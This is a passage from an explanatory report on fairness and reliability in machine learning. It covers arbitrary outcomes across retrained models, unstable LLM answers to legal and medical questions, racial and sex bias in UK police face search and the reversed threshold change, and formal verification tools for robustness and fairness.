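Cooper and colleagues found that individual models trained on the same task had very different error rates for the same group. When they averaged over many models, the gaps between groups almost disappeared in nearly every task. On COMPAS, the rate of wrong predictions that someone would reoffend differed by 2 to 3 percentage points between white and non-white defendants. A researcher who trains only a handful of models may therefore report a large disparity that is mostly due to chance.

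The data could still contain prejudice, because Cooper and colleagues measured errors against recorded outcomes. If those records are consistently prejudiced, every model can learn the same prejudice, and the models will agree with one another.

Debugging relies on a failure having a source. Some of a network's neurons produce any given decision, but if the decision depends on the random seed, those neurons may not contain any prejudiced pattern learned from the data, and a search for a responsible neuron may find nothing that explains the decision. Black and colleagues prove that two networks can make the same decision on every input while their gradients, which many debugging tools use, differ arbitrarily almost everywhere. In the German credit data, two networks that differed only in their seed had on average fewer than two of the five attributes that most influenced a person's result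 in common.

Before looking for the cause of a discriminatory pair, a lender could retrain the model several times to see whether the pair recurs. A pair that appears in nearly every copy probably reflects the data or the design, while one that appears in a single copy is probably an accident of training. Even an accidental pair breaks the specification, and the applicant is treated unfairly if that copy is in use.

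### Asking a language model twice

A language model can also give different answers without any retraining. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains that even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Computers round the results when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order, or on different hardware, can give a slightly different total. That difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then change.

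*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models, now outdated, on 500 disputes that had split American appeal judges. It asked each model 20 times per dispute, at temperature 0, which side should win. The answer changed between runs on 10.6% of the disputes for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

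Newer models still give different recommendations when the same case is resubmitted. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, submitted 107 real cancer cases four times each through the companies' ordinary websites. The recommended type of treatment differed between the first answer and later ones in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. The websites don't let users set the temperature, so deliberate randomness probably explains part of the variation.

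*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) found more stability at temperature 0 on 60 yes-or-no dilemmas. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 95% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for every dilemma it answered. However, three runs can miss instability, because a model that gives its less common answer 10% of the time will still look stable in 73% of such tests. Two different models disagreed 21% of the time, compared with at most 10% for two runs of the same model. The choice of supplier may matter even more for an employer, since in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) three language models failed to agree on 39% of the same résumés.

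When the law gives a clear answer, the best models can be completely stable. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with AI models an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, though Posner and Saran note that some judges may have been using legitimate discretion. In an earlier study of a war crimes appeal, *Judge AI* (2026), they ran GPT-4o twice with the same 100 seeds. The outcome changed for 24 of them, but the overall influence of precedent and sympathy did not change significantly.

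Rerunning a model seems to change mostly close decisions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) supports this with a model that returns a verdict and a probability. When the model graded the same set of answers in five identical passes, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and the average probability for each of these was between 0.4 and 0.6. Unlike in the retraining experiments, the unstable decisions here could be identified from the model's confidence.

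### Averaging and abstaining

Training several models and taking a majority vote reduces the effect of chance, but a vote of 51 to 50 is still nearly arbitrary. Black and colleagues therefore had the group abstain unless coin tosses would be unlikely to produce so large a majority. Under their 5% threshold, at least nine of ten models must agree, or 15 of 20. A group of five always abstains, even when unanimous, because five fair coins all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

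| Data | People on whom at least one of 24 single models dissents | Abstentions with 10 models | Abstentions with 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Census Income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |

No two groups of ten or more models gave opposite decisions to anyone in the test data, though one group could abstain on a person another group accepted.

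Abstaining leaves the most people without a prediction where decisions are most arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues abstained when self-consistency fell below 0.75, which happens once 15 of 101 models differ from the rest. On COMPAS, that would leave almost half of the people without a prediction. On Census Income, the rule cut the error rate from 17% to 8% among the people who got a prediction. The error rate among the rest was close to 40%, so a single model would have got many of those wrong. Averaging the models in batches before comparing them reduced abstentions, but the error rate was then 14%.

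Somebody still has to decide the remaining cases, and people can be inconsistent too, as the judges in the car accident experiment were. The extra delay may also affect some groups more than others. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement between models disproportionately affects minority groups. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw such a pattern, although on Census Income their method abstained more often for men. Running ten models also takes about ten times as much computation as running one.

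Neither remedy corrects errors that all the models share. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that the models consistently got wrong, so agreement among the models did not mean they were right.

A lender can also benefit from multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) starts from the observation that equally accurate models can differ in fairness, so a developer can choose the less discriminatory one. The results of Cooper and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a model may show the smallest disparity in one test by chance.

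### Whether a random choice can be fair

Some arbitrariness may be harmless. If two applicants are equally deserving and there is money for one loan, a coin toss treats them equally. The lottery described in the first section also satisfies individual fairness, unlike a hard threshold. Lockfisch and colleagues report that Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider isolated arbitrary decisions not inherently wrong, unless some other right requires a reason. They argue that patients have such a right. Judges' decisions seem to be another exception. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge from the bench for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss.

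A trained model also works poorly as a lottery. A fair lottery would include only borderline cases and give each person known odds, but retraining can reverse confident predictions too. The draw also happens only once, during training, so the model repeats the same arbitrary choice whenever the same person applies. Suppose a borderline applicant has a 50% chance with each of five lenders. She has a 97% chance of at least one acceptance if the lenders use independently trained models, but only a 50% chance if they all buy the same model, because every application would then get the same answer.

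## Records of deployed systems

Police forces across the United Kingdom search the same national collection of custody photographs with the same face recognition software, so a bias in that software can affect people anywhere in the country. The system is unusually well documented, with records that include a laboratory test, internal police documents and an official inspection. They show that police chiefs learned of a bias in 2024, changed a setting to reduce it, and reversed the change a month later.

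### A test with 401 volunteers

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns the most similar custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory test that police run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

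Modern face search systems use a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then compare two lists to get a similarity score. A photograph counts as a possible match if its score reaches a set threshold. The system can return a photograph of somebody else (a false match) or leave out the right person even though that person is in the database (a missed match).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured missed matches and false matches in the Cognitec software that the police use. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and used custody-style photographs, snapshots and selfies of them. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's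 own custody-style photograph in the database and 3,914 without it, so any match in the second set was false.

| Threshold | Searches that returned the true match | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Nearly all the false matches for Black volunteers involved women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Results broken down only by race would not have shown this difference between women and men.

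The differences between the White volunteers and the other two groups are too large to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. The rate of 0.04% is about one false match in 1,600 searches, so one more false match would have halved the ratio between the groups. The rate for Black women has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The rates also don't apply directly to the real database, which is more than a hundred times larger and gives each search many more chances of a false match. If every photograph had the same small, independent chance of matching, a rate of 2.7% in the test would become more than 90% in the full database. Finding no false matches in 3,914 searches at 0.9 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.08%, which would become about 8% by the same calculation. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of size, because false matches are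 not independent.

The real disparity could be smaller than the measured one, because a false match usually shows someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the search picture. The test database had about 30,000 photographs each of Black women and White men. If the real database resembles recent arrests, it has about 190,000 photographs of Black women and 13 million of White men. A search for a White man could then falsely match over 400 times as many photographs of White men as in the test, while a search for a Black woman could falsely match about six times as many photographs of Black women.

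### Different faces treated as the same

A false match is almost the reverse of brittleness, because the software gives two different people a score that suggests they are the same person. Making the network less sensitive to small changes would not necessarily prevent false matches. For example, a network that turned every photograph into the same list of numbers would be perfectly robust, but it would match every pair of people.

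The unequal rates are a group disparity, which a tester can find only by counting errors over many people in each group. The rates don't come from discriminatory pairs, because nobody can change a person's race in a photograph and leave the rest of the face unchanged.

Missed matches are closer to brittleness, because a change of lighting or expression can be enough to make the software score two photographs of the same person as if they showed different people. The rate of these errors also differed by race. At a threshold of 0.9, which eliminated false matches in the test, the search returned the true match for 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers.

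A false match puts someone in the database at risk, not the unknown person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated which groups those at risk would come from if each group's share of the submitted pictures matched its share of police arrests. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the false matches at the top of the list, at a threshold of 0.7.

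| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

These shares are based on the balanced test database, so they probably overstate the disparity in the real one. They also depend heavily on whose pictures officers submit. When the laboratory ran the same number of searches for every group, Black women accounted for 37% of the false top matches instead of 9%.

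### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

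According to the documents, the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex but did significant damage to police work. The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how much useful information the police lost, because it includes both true and false matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches. Pictures from crime scenes are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so the police probably lost a larger share.

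The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office states that the search returns the true match more than 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the search reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the differences in false matches were large.

Changing the threshold does not change the network or the scores it gives to photographs. A threshold can reduce errors for every group while making the disparity between groups larger in relative terms. With equal numbers of searches for each group, a threshold of 0.7 cut false top matches showing White men by about 90% compared with no threshold, but cut those showing Black women by only about 37%.

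A different threshold for each group would narrow the gap with fewer missed matches. For Black women, a threshold of 0.85 gave false matches in 1.2% of searches and returned 98.0% of true matches. For White men, a threshold of 0.75 gave false matches in 1.6% of searches and returned 99.3% of true matches. But an officer would have to judge an unknown person's race and sex and choose the threshold accordingly, which is the kind of treatment that tests for discriminatory pairs are meant to detect.

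### The replacement

The Home Office chose to replace the software. The police had already updated the search algorithm in 2021, and tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches, but more false matches for women than for men.

The National Physical Laboratory used similar methods to test the new algorithm, which comes from IDEMIA. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings where performance doesn't vary significantly between groups. The police would have to use those settings to get this result. The old software also had a setting with no false matches in the test, but the police gave up a higher threshold because it produced too few leads. If the new algorithm separates true matches from false ones more clearly, the police will lose fewer leads by using a safe threshold. Its ability to do this with poor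 pictures will matter more than its results on good ones.

In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the new algorithm early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. It is not clear whether it has. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that the system was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so it was probably running the old software for at least part of their inspection.

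### What the inspectors found

The Home Office had argued that human checks protect the public from the bias, because a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer then looks for other evidence, and no decision rests on the software alone. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services examined whether this happens in practice and published its findings on 11 November 2026.

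Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspection. It reports that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead to follow up, not evidence. Some checked too little before acting, and in a small number of cases relying on a match led to inappropriate action. Officers also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The laboratory's volunteers sat for clear photographs, so its error rates may not apply to searches like these.

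Police run so many searches that even occasional failures to check matter. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the inspectorate in reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. About 74% returned at least one possible match. Some of these searches may not have used the national database, but a 74% rate is hard to reconcile with a threshold as strict as the one that cut the rate to 14%.

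In 2025 the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and not to close any investigation before trying one (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*). Its later report also criticised the lack of a comprehensive law on the technology. A week before that report appeared, the government published its response to a consultation on such a law, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

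### Differences across the industry

Many face recognition algorithms, like Cognitec's, have unequal error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people, and Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reported the results in 2019. When the algorithms compared two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, false match rates commonly differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. These rates tended to be highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false matches than men. Rates of missed matches differed much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

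Some algorithms that searched large databases showed no detectable demographic differences in false matches. Many algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the disparity depends partly on whose photographs a developer trains on. This evidence is indirect because NIST tests algorithms without seeing how their developers trained them.

More recent figures show that high overall accuracy has not eliminated the differences. According to an analysis covered by the Federation of American Scientists and cited by CaraComp, the best-performing algorithm as of March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. NIST uses these groups in its continuing tests. The ratio compares the two extremes of many groups and doesn't show how common false matches are. If the men had one false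 match in a million comparisons, the women would have one in about 2,800. That rate might be negligible when a phone checks its owner's face, but a search that compares one picture with millions of others could produce many false matches.

### A pedestrian with changing labels

A crash in Arizona shows what brittleness can look like in a deployed system. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

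Each time an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, which it needed to predict where the object would go. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as newly detected, and sometimes as stationary. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before reacting, a delay designed to avoid braking for false alarms.

Neighbouring sensor readings of the same person got different labels, much as neighbouring video frames did in the experiments described earlier. The car's log records these changes but not their cause, which could be a neural network, the way the software combined its sensors, or both. The software was also not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The board found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a mobile phone. If the software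 had kept an object's past positions when its label changed, the brittleness would have had less effect, though the classifier would have been no steadier.

### Eye scans that a model would not read

A medical model can limit wrong answers by giving no answer in some cases, but this may leave many cases unassessed. In 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google reported on a neural network that screened eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes. The company had built it to reject poor-quality photographs. Eleven clinics in Thailand used it, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many of the clinics could not darken the room properly, so their photographs were worse than the ones used to develop the model.

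Nurses sometimes thought they could read a rejected photograph themselves, but a rejection could still mean a referral to a specialist, and some patients would have to travel far for the appointment. Models that abstain on uncertain cases can create this kind of problem, and a test that counted only the accuracy of the answers given would miss it. The records don't show how many patients whose photographs were rejected had eye disease, or how many of them would have been misdiagnosed by a model that didn't reject photographs.

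### Famous cases without a neural network

The COMPAS risk score, used in American courts, is one of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias, though it is not a neural network. It is calculated from a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the score had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

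The other case is a commercial score that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The researchers could trace the bias to the use of cost as the prediction target because they had the score's inputs and outputs and the patients' medical records. They then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, which reduced the bias by 84%.

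Both cases are relevant to neural networks, though neither is evidence about defects specific to them. A neural network trained to predict arrests or medical spending would learn the same distorted target, and searching its neurons for a fault would probably miss the cause.

### Harm that nobody records

By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the Police National Database, according to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey describe. The lack of reports isn't strong evidence of safety, because the inspectors found that police didn't always log their searches. A person could become a suspect without any record of the reason, and nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

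Mistakes are more likely to become public when they lead to an arrest. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face search matched a poor security-camera image with his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. He sued, and a 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone solely because of a face search. If officers had only questioned him and accepted his answers, the error might never have become public.

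Regulators can miss problems as well. Police chiefs had known about the bias in the national database for more than a year when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, learned of it in late November 2025. The ICO complained about learning of it so late in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

Even a complete count of errors can be hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny describes a trial in Western Australia in which police scanned about 1.38 million faces with live cameras, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces scanned. If each arrest followed one correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, about 7% of the alerts were wrong. The first rate describes a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, while the second indicates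 how far an officer should trust an alert. Both rates include only the alerts that police recognised as incorrect.

A disparity in the records may also start before the software is involved. Bot Mutiny reports that 24% of the people whom officers in South Wales selected for face scans in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the population. Replacing the network would not change whom officers choose to scan. The National Physical Laboratory found that the mix of people in the submitted pictures can affect who appears in the results more than bias in the algorithm does. The laboratory needed volunteers whose identities it knew and equal numbers of photographs from each group to separate the two effects, and police records do not provide these.

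## What formal verification has proved and disproved

Laboratory tests and records of use cover only the inputs that someone tried. Suppose a network violates a specification on one loan application in a million. A lender who tries 100,000 random applications has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and would need to try about three million to have a 95% chance of finding it. Gradient searches do much better than random trials but can still miss failures. A proof covers every input in a stated region.

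### Bounding every score at once

The simplest way to get such a proof is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Ma and colleagues apply it to the loan network over its whole input range, with x1 from 0 to 8 and x2 from −1 to 1. The first neuron receives x1 + 6·x2, which lies between −6 and 14. After ReLU, h1 lies between 0 and 14, and the same reasoning gives the same range for h2. Their sum therefore can't exceed 28, and the score, 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2, can't fall below −1.8.

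No applicant actually scores anywhere near −1.8, because the first neuron reaches 14 only when x2 is 1, and the second only when x2 is −1. The calculation treats the neurons as independent, so its bound is valid but loose. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" because they greatly overestimate the possible outputs, but that they work well in practice.

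A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose the value z that enters a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The output h then never rises above the straight line

h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

This is called the triangular relaxation because the line forms a triangle with the bent ReLU curve. In the loan network, l is −6 and u is 14, so h1 is at most 0.7·(x1 + 6·x2 + 6) and h2 is at most 0.7·(x1 − 6·x2 + 6). Adding these bounds cancels the x2 terms and leaves 1.4·x1 + 8.4, which is at most 19.6.

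| Method | Highest possible h1 + h2 | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 28 | −1.8 |
| Triangular relaxation | 19.6 | −0.96 |
| Exact values | 16 | −0.6 |

### Splitting the region

Loose bounds can fail to prove a property that is true. Suppose the lender wants to prove that everyone with x1 between 0 and 3 gets the loan, whatever their spending. This is true, since the lowest score in that region is 0.1. But plain intervals only show that scores stay above −0.8, and the triangular relaxation only shows that they stay above −0.08. Neither method can therefore rule out a rejected applicant, though neither has found one.

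Branch and bound resolves such cases by cutting the region into pieces and bounding each one. If x2 lies between 0 and 0.5, h1 is at most 6 and h2 is at most 3. If x2 lies between 0.5 and 1, h1 is at most 9 and h2 is zero. The sum is at most 9 in both strips, and by symmetry also in the two strips where x2 is negative. Four strips are therefore enough to prove with plain intervals that no score falls below 0.1. The result also rules out discriminatory pairs within this age range, because everyone in it gets the same decision.

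If a piece remains unclear, the program cuts it again, and if it finds a real violation, it stops and reports the counterexample. Over the whole input range, strips of width w give a lower bound of −0.6 − 0.6·w. The bound is −1.8 for one strip of width 2 and −0.9 for four strips of width 0.5, and it approaches the exact value of −0.6 as the strips get thinner.

A program can also split on the neurons, treating each combination of active and inactive neurons separately, as PyFair does. Within each combination the score is a weighted sum, so the program can find its exact minimum, but each extra neuron can double the number of combinations. In a small region many neurons stay active or stay inactive, so the program can ignore most combinations. Larger networks and larger regions leave more neurons to split on.

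No known method avoids this growth in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that help explain why. They are built from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions. A puzzle with v variables and c conditions becomes a ReLU network with c + 2v hidden neurons. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Particular cases can still be manageable, and four tools in the competition solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables.

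### Proving that two copies always agree

A fairness proof has to compare two runs of the same network. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGemini*, link two copies for this purpose, as PyFair does in its searches, so that the copies share the ordinary attributes but not the protected ones. Xie and colleagues prove that the original network has no discriminatory pairs exactly when

for every input to the combined network, both copies choose the same class.

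A verifier built for robustness or safety can check this statement, so fairness needs no separate kind of solver.

Bounding the two copies separately is not enough. If the lender again gives the loan network an x1 of 4.5 for everyone, no discriminatory pair can exist, but the score still varies between −0.05 and 0.1 depending on x2. Separate bounds therefore cannot rule out that one copy accepts an applicant whom the other rejects. Splitting the range of x2 into strips rules this out for most strips, but those containing the decision boundary, near 0.917 and −0.917, remain undecided however thin they get. A verifier that records that both copies receive the same x2 can subtract one score from the other and get exactly zero.

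### What fairness verifiers found

Xie and colleagues trained 120 small networks, each with 40 to 120 neurons in four hidden layers, on the German credit and COMPAS data. They trained half on a biased version of the data and half on an unbiased version. The verifier checked narrow questions, such as whether age could change the credit decision for someone with a house and whether race could change the COMPAS prediction for a woman under 25.

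| Training data | Networks | Counterexample found | Proved fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| With bias | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Without bias | 60 | 17 | 43 |

The verifier resolved every query within the time limit. Removing the bias from the data helped a great deal, but more than a quarter of the networks trained on the cleaned data still had a discriminatory pair. Verification time rose steeply with the number of neurons. For the biased COMPAS data, it averaged 2 seconds with 40 neurons, 37 seconds with 80 and 226 seconds with 120.

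Questions about the whole population are harder to answer. Xie and colleagues approached them by repeatedly splitting the input space and adding up the parts they could prove free of discriminatory pairs. On COMPAS networks with 50 to 250 hidden neurons, their tool proved an average of 51% of the space fair within 30 minutes, compared with 27% for an earlier tool, Libra. The other 49% includes regions that the tool did not have time to resolve, so it is not necessarily unfair. It also doesn't correspond to 49% of defendants, because much of the input space consists of combinations of attributes that few or no real people have.

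Fairify, the tool that found a pair PyFair had missed, also divides the input space into parts. Zhang and Sun report that, in tests on 25 classifiers that fairness researchers often use, it found a counterexample in 19, left six undecided and proved none fair. One of these networks predicts income from the Census Income data with 85% accuracy. In 178 minutes, Fairify checked 21 of the 16,000 parts, found counterexamples in 15 and could not decide the other six. At that speed, the whole space would take about three months. A newer tool, FairQuant, calculates bounds symbolically and refines the regions still unclear, but Zhang and Sun note that it also leaves some of the space undecided.

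Unsurprisingly, verifiers find many counterexamples. If a protected attribute has any influence on the score, it can change the decision for an input close enough to the threshold, and one such input is enough to disprove fairness. A counterexample is therefore weak evidence of how many people the network treats unfairly, as Huang and colleagues' tests of bank networks showed.

### The largest networks

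The annual verification competition is the easiest way to follow progress on larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

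The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds similar to the triangular relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
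| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG16, was among the easier ones for the winning tool, although some of its 18 properties allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but the winning tool could not settle more than a third of their problems. The transformer set is harder than a random sample because its designers left out problems that were easy to prove or had an easily found counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the set has too few known counterexamples to reliably show whether a tool gives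 wrong proofs.

A basic entry called SuperSimple runs a gradient search for counterexamples, then tries to prove the property from bounds alone, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982, which shows how much splitting adds. On a set where the designers had hidden counterexamples from gradient methods, SuperSimple found none, while the winner found 45.

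Some of the regions are also very small. In one set, the networks recognise indoor objects while the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of 100 such properties, but these proofs do not show that a robot can safely make much larger movements, such as turning its head.

A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it has a bug. The competition's organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug for its invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so an input extremely close to the boundary can get a different answer from the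 one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

Current language models are far beyond the reach of these methods. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the older models in the medical audits, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG16 and a million times as many as the small transformers. Language models also generate text one word at a time, and each word affects the next, so a proof about a long answer would have to cover many linked runs of the network.

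Even stating the property is difficult, because "every paraphrase of this sentence" is not a range of numbers. The sentence filters in the table use a box of numbers as an approximation. Their designers generated paraphrases of questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and a language model turned each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the paraphrases of one sentence, and the verifier checked whether a small classifier gave the same answer throughout the box. In 61% of cases, the classifier's answer changed somewhere inside the box. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, and some counterexamples inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

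None of the competition's problems concerned fairness. Its original format for properties could not describe two runs of the same network, which a fairness proof needs. A format introduced in 2026 can, and tool developers have largely adopted it, so future competitions could include fairness.

### Training that builds the proof in

Networks are easier to verify if they are trained for it. Certified training replaces the search used in adversarial training with interval bounds. It reduces the upper limit these bounds place on the error, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds tight. Its measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

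Ladner and colleagues report that a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained in this way classified 57.2% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained model in the earlier table scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack, but only the 35.5% is a guaranteed minimum. A company that wanted the guarantee would have to accept far more mistakes on ordinary images.

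The loss of accuracy is smaller for smaller changes. With a limit of 2/255, the same design reached 83.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.0% certified accuracy. A wider version reached 85.4% on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one, so the wider network may be robust on more images than the verifier could prove.

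Zhang and Sun try to build fairness into training without running a verifier on the finished network. They start with random weights close to zero. Such a network gives nearly everyone the same answer, so it is easy to prove fair, and Fairify did so for all six of their starting networks in 2 to 38 minutes. They then train the network while randomly replacing the protected attribute in the training records. If the attribute has k possible values, each record keeps its true value with probability

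p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise gets one of the other values at random. With two values and γ = 0, for example, the attribute becomes a coin toss. Their method looks for a γ at which the attribute's effects on the weights cancel out on average, so that training should not make the network depend on it.

The table compares ordinary training with this method. The third column gives the share of people in the test data whose prediction changed when the researchers changed only the trait. After fair training, no predictions changed.

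| Data | Trait | Predictions changed, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | race | 3.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank marketing | age | 15.8% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| German credit | age | 11.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| COMPAS | race | 9.9% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Health insurance claims | sex | 35.9% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law school | sex | 74.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

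Only COMPAS had a large drop in accuracy, of nearly five percentage points. In the law school network, sex affected three quarters of the predictions, but removing its influence barely reduced accuracy, so using it had apparently helped little.

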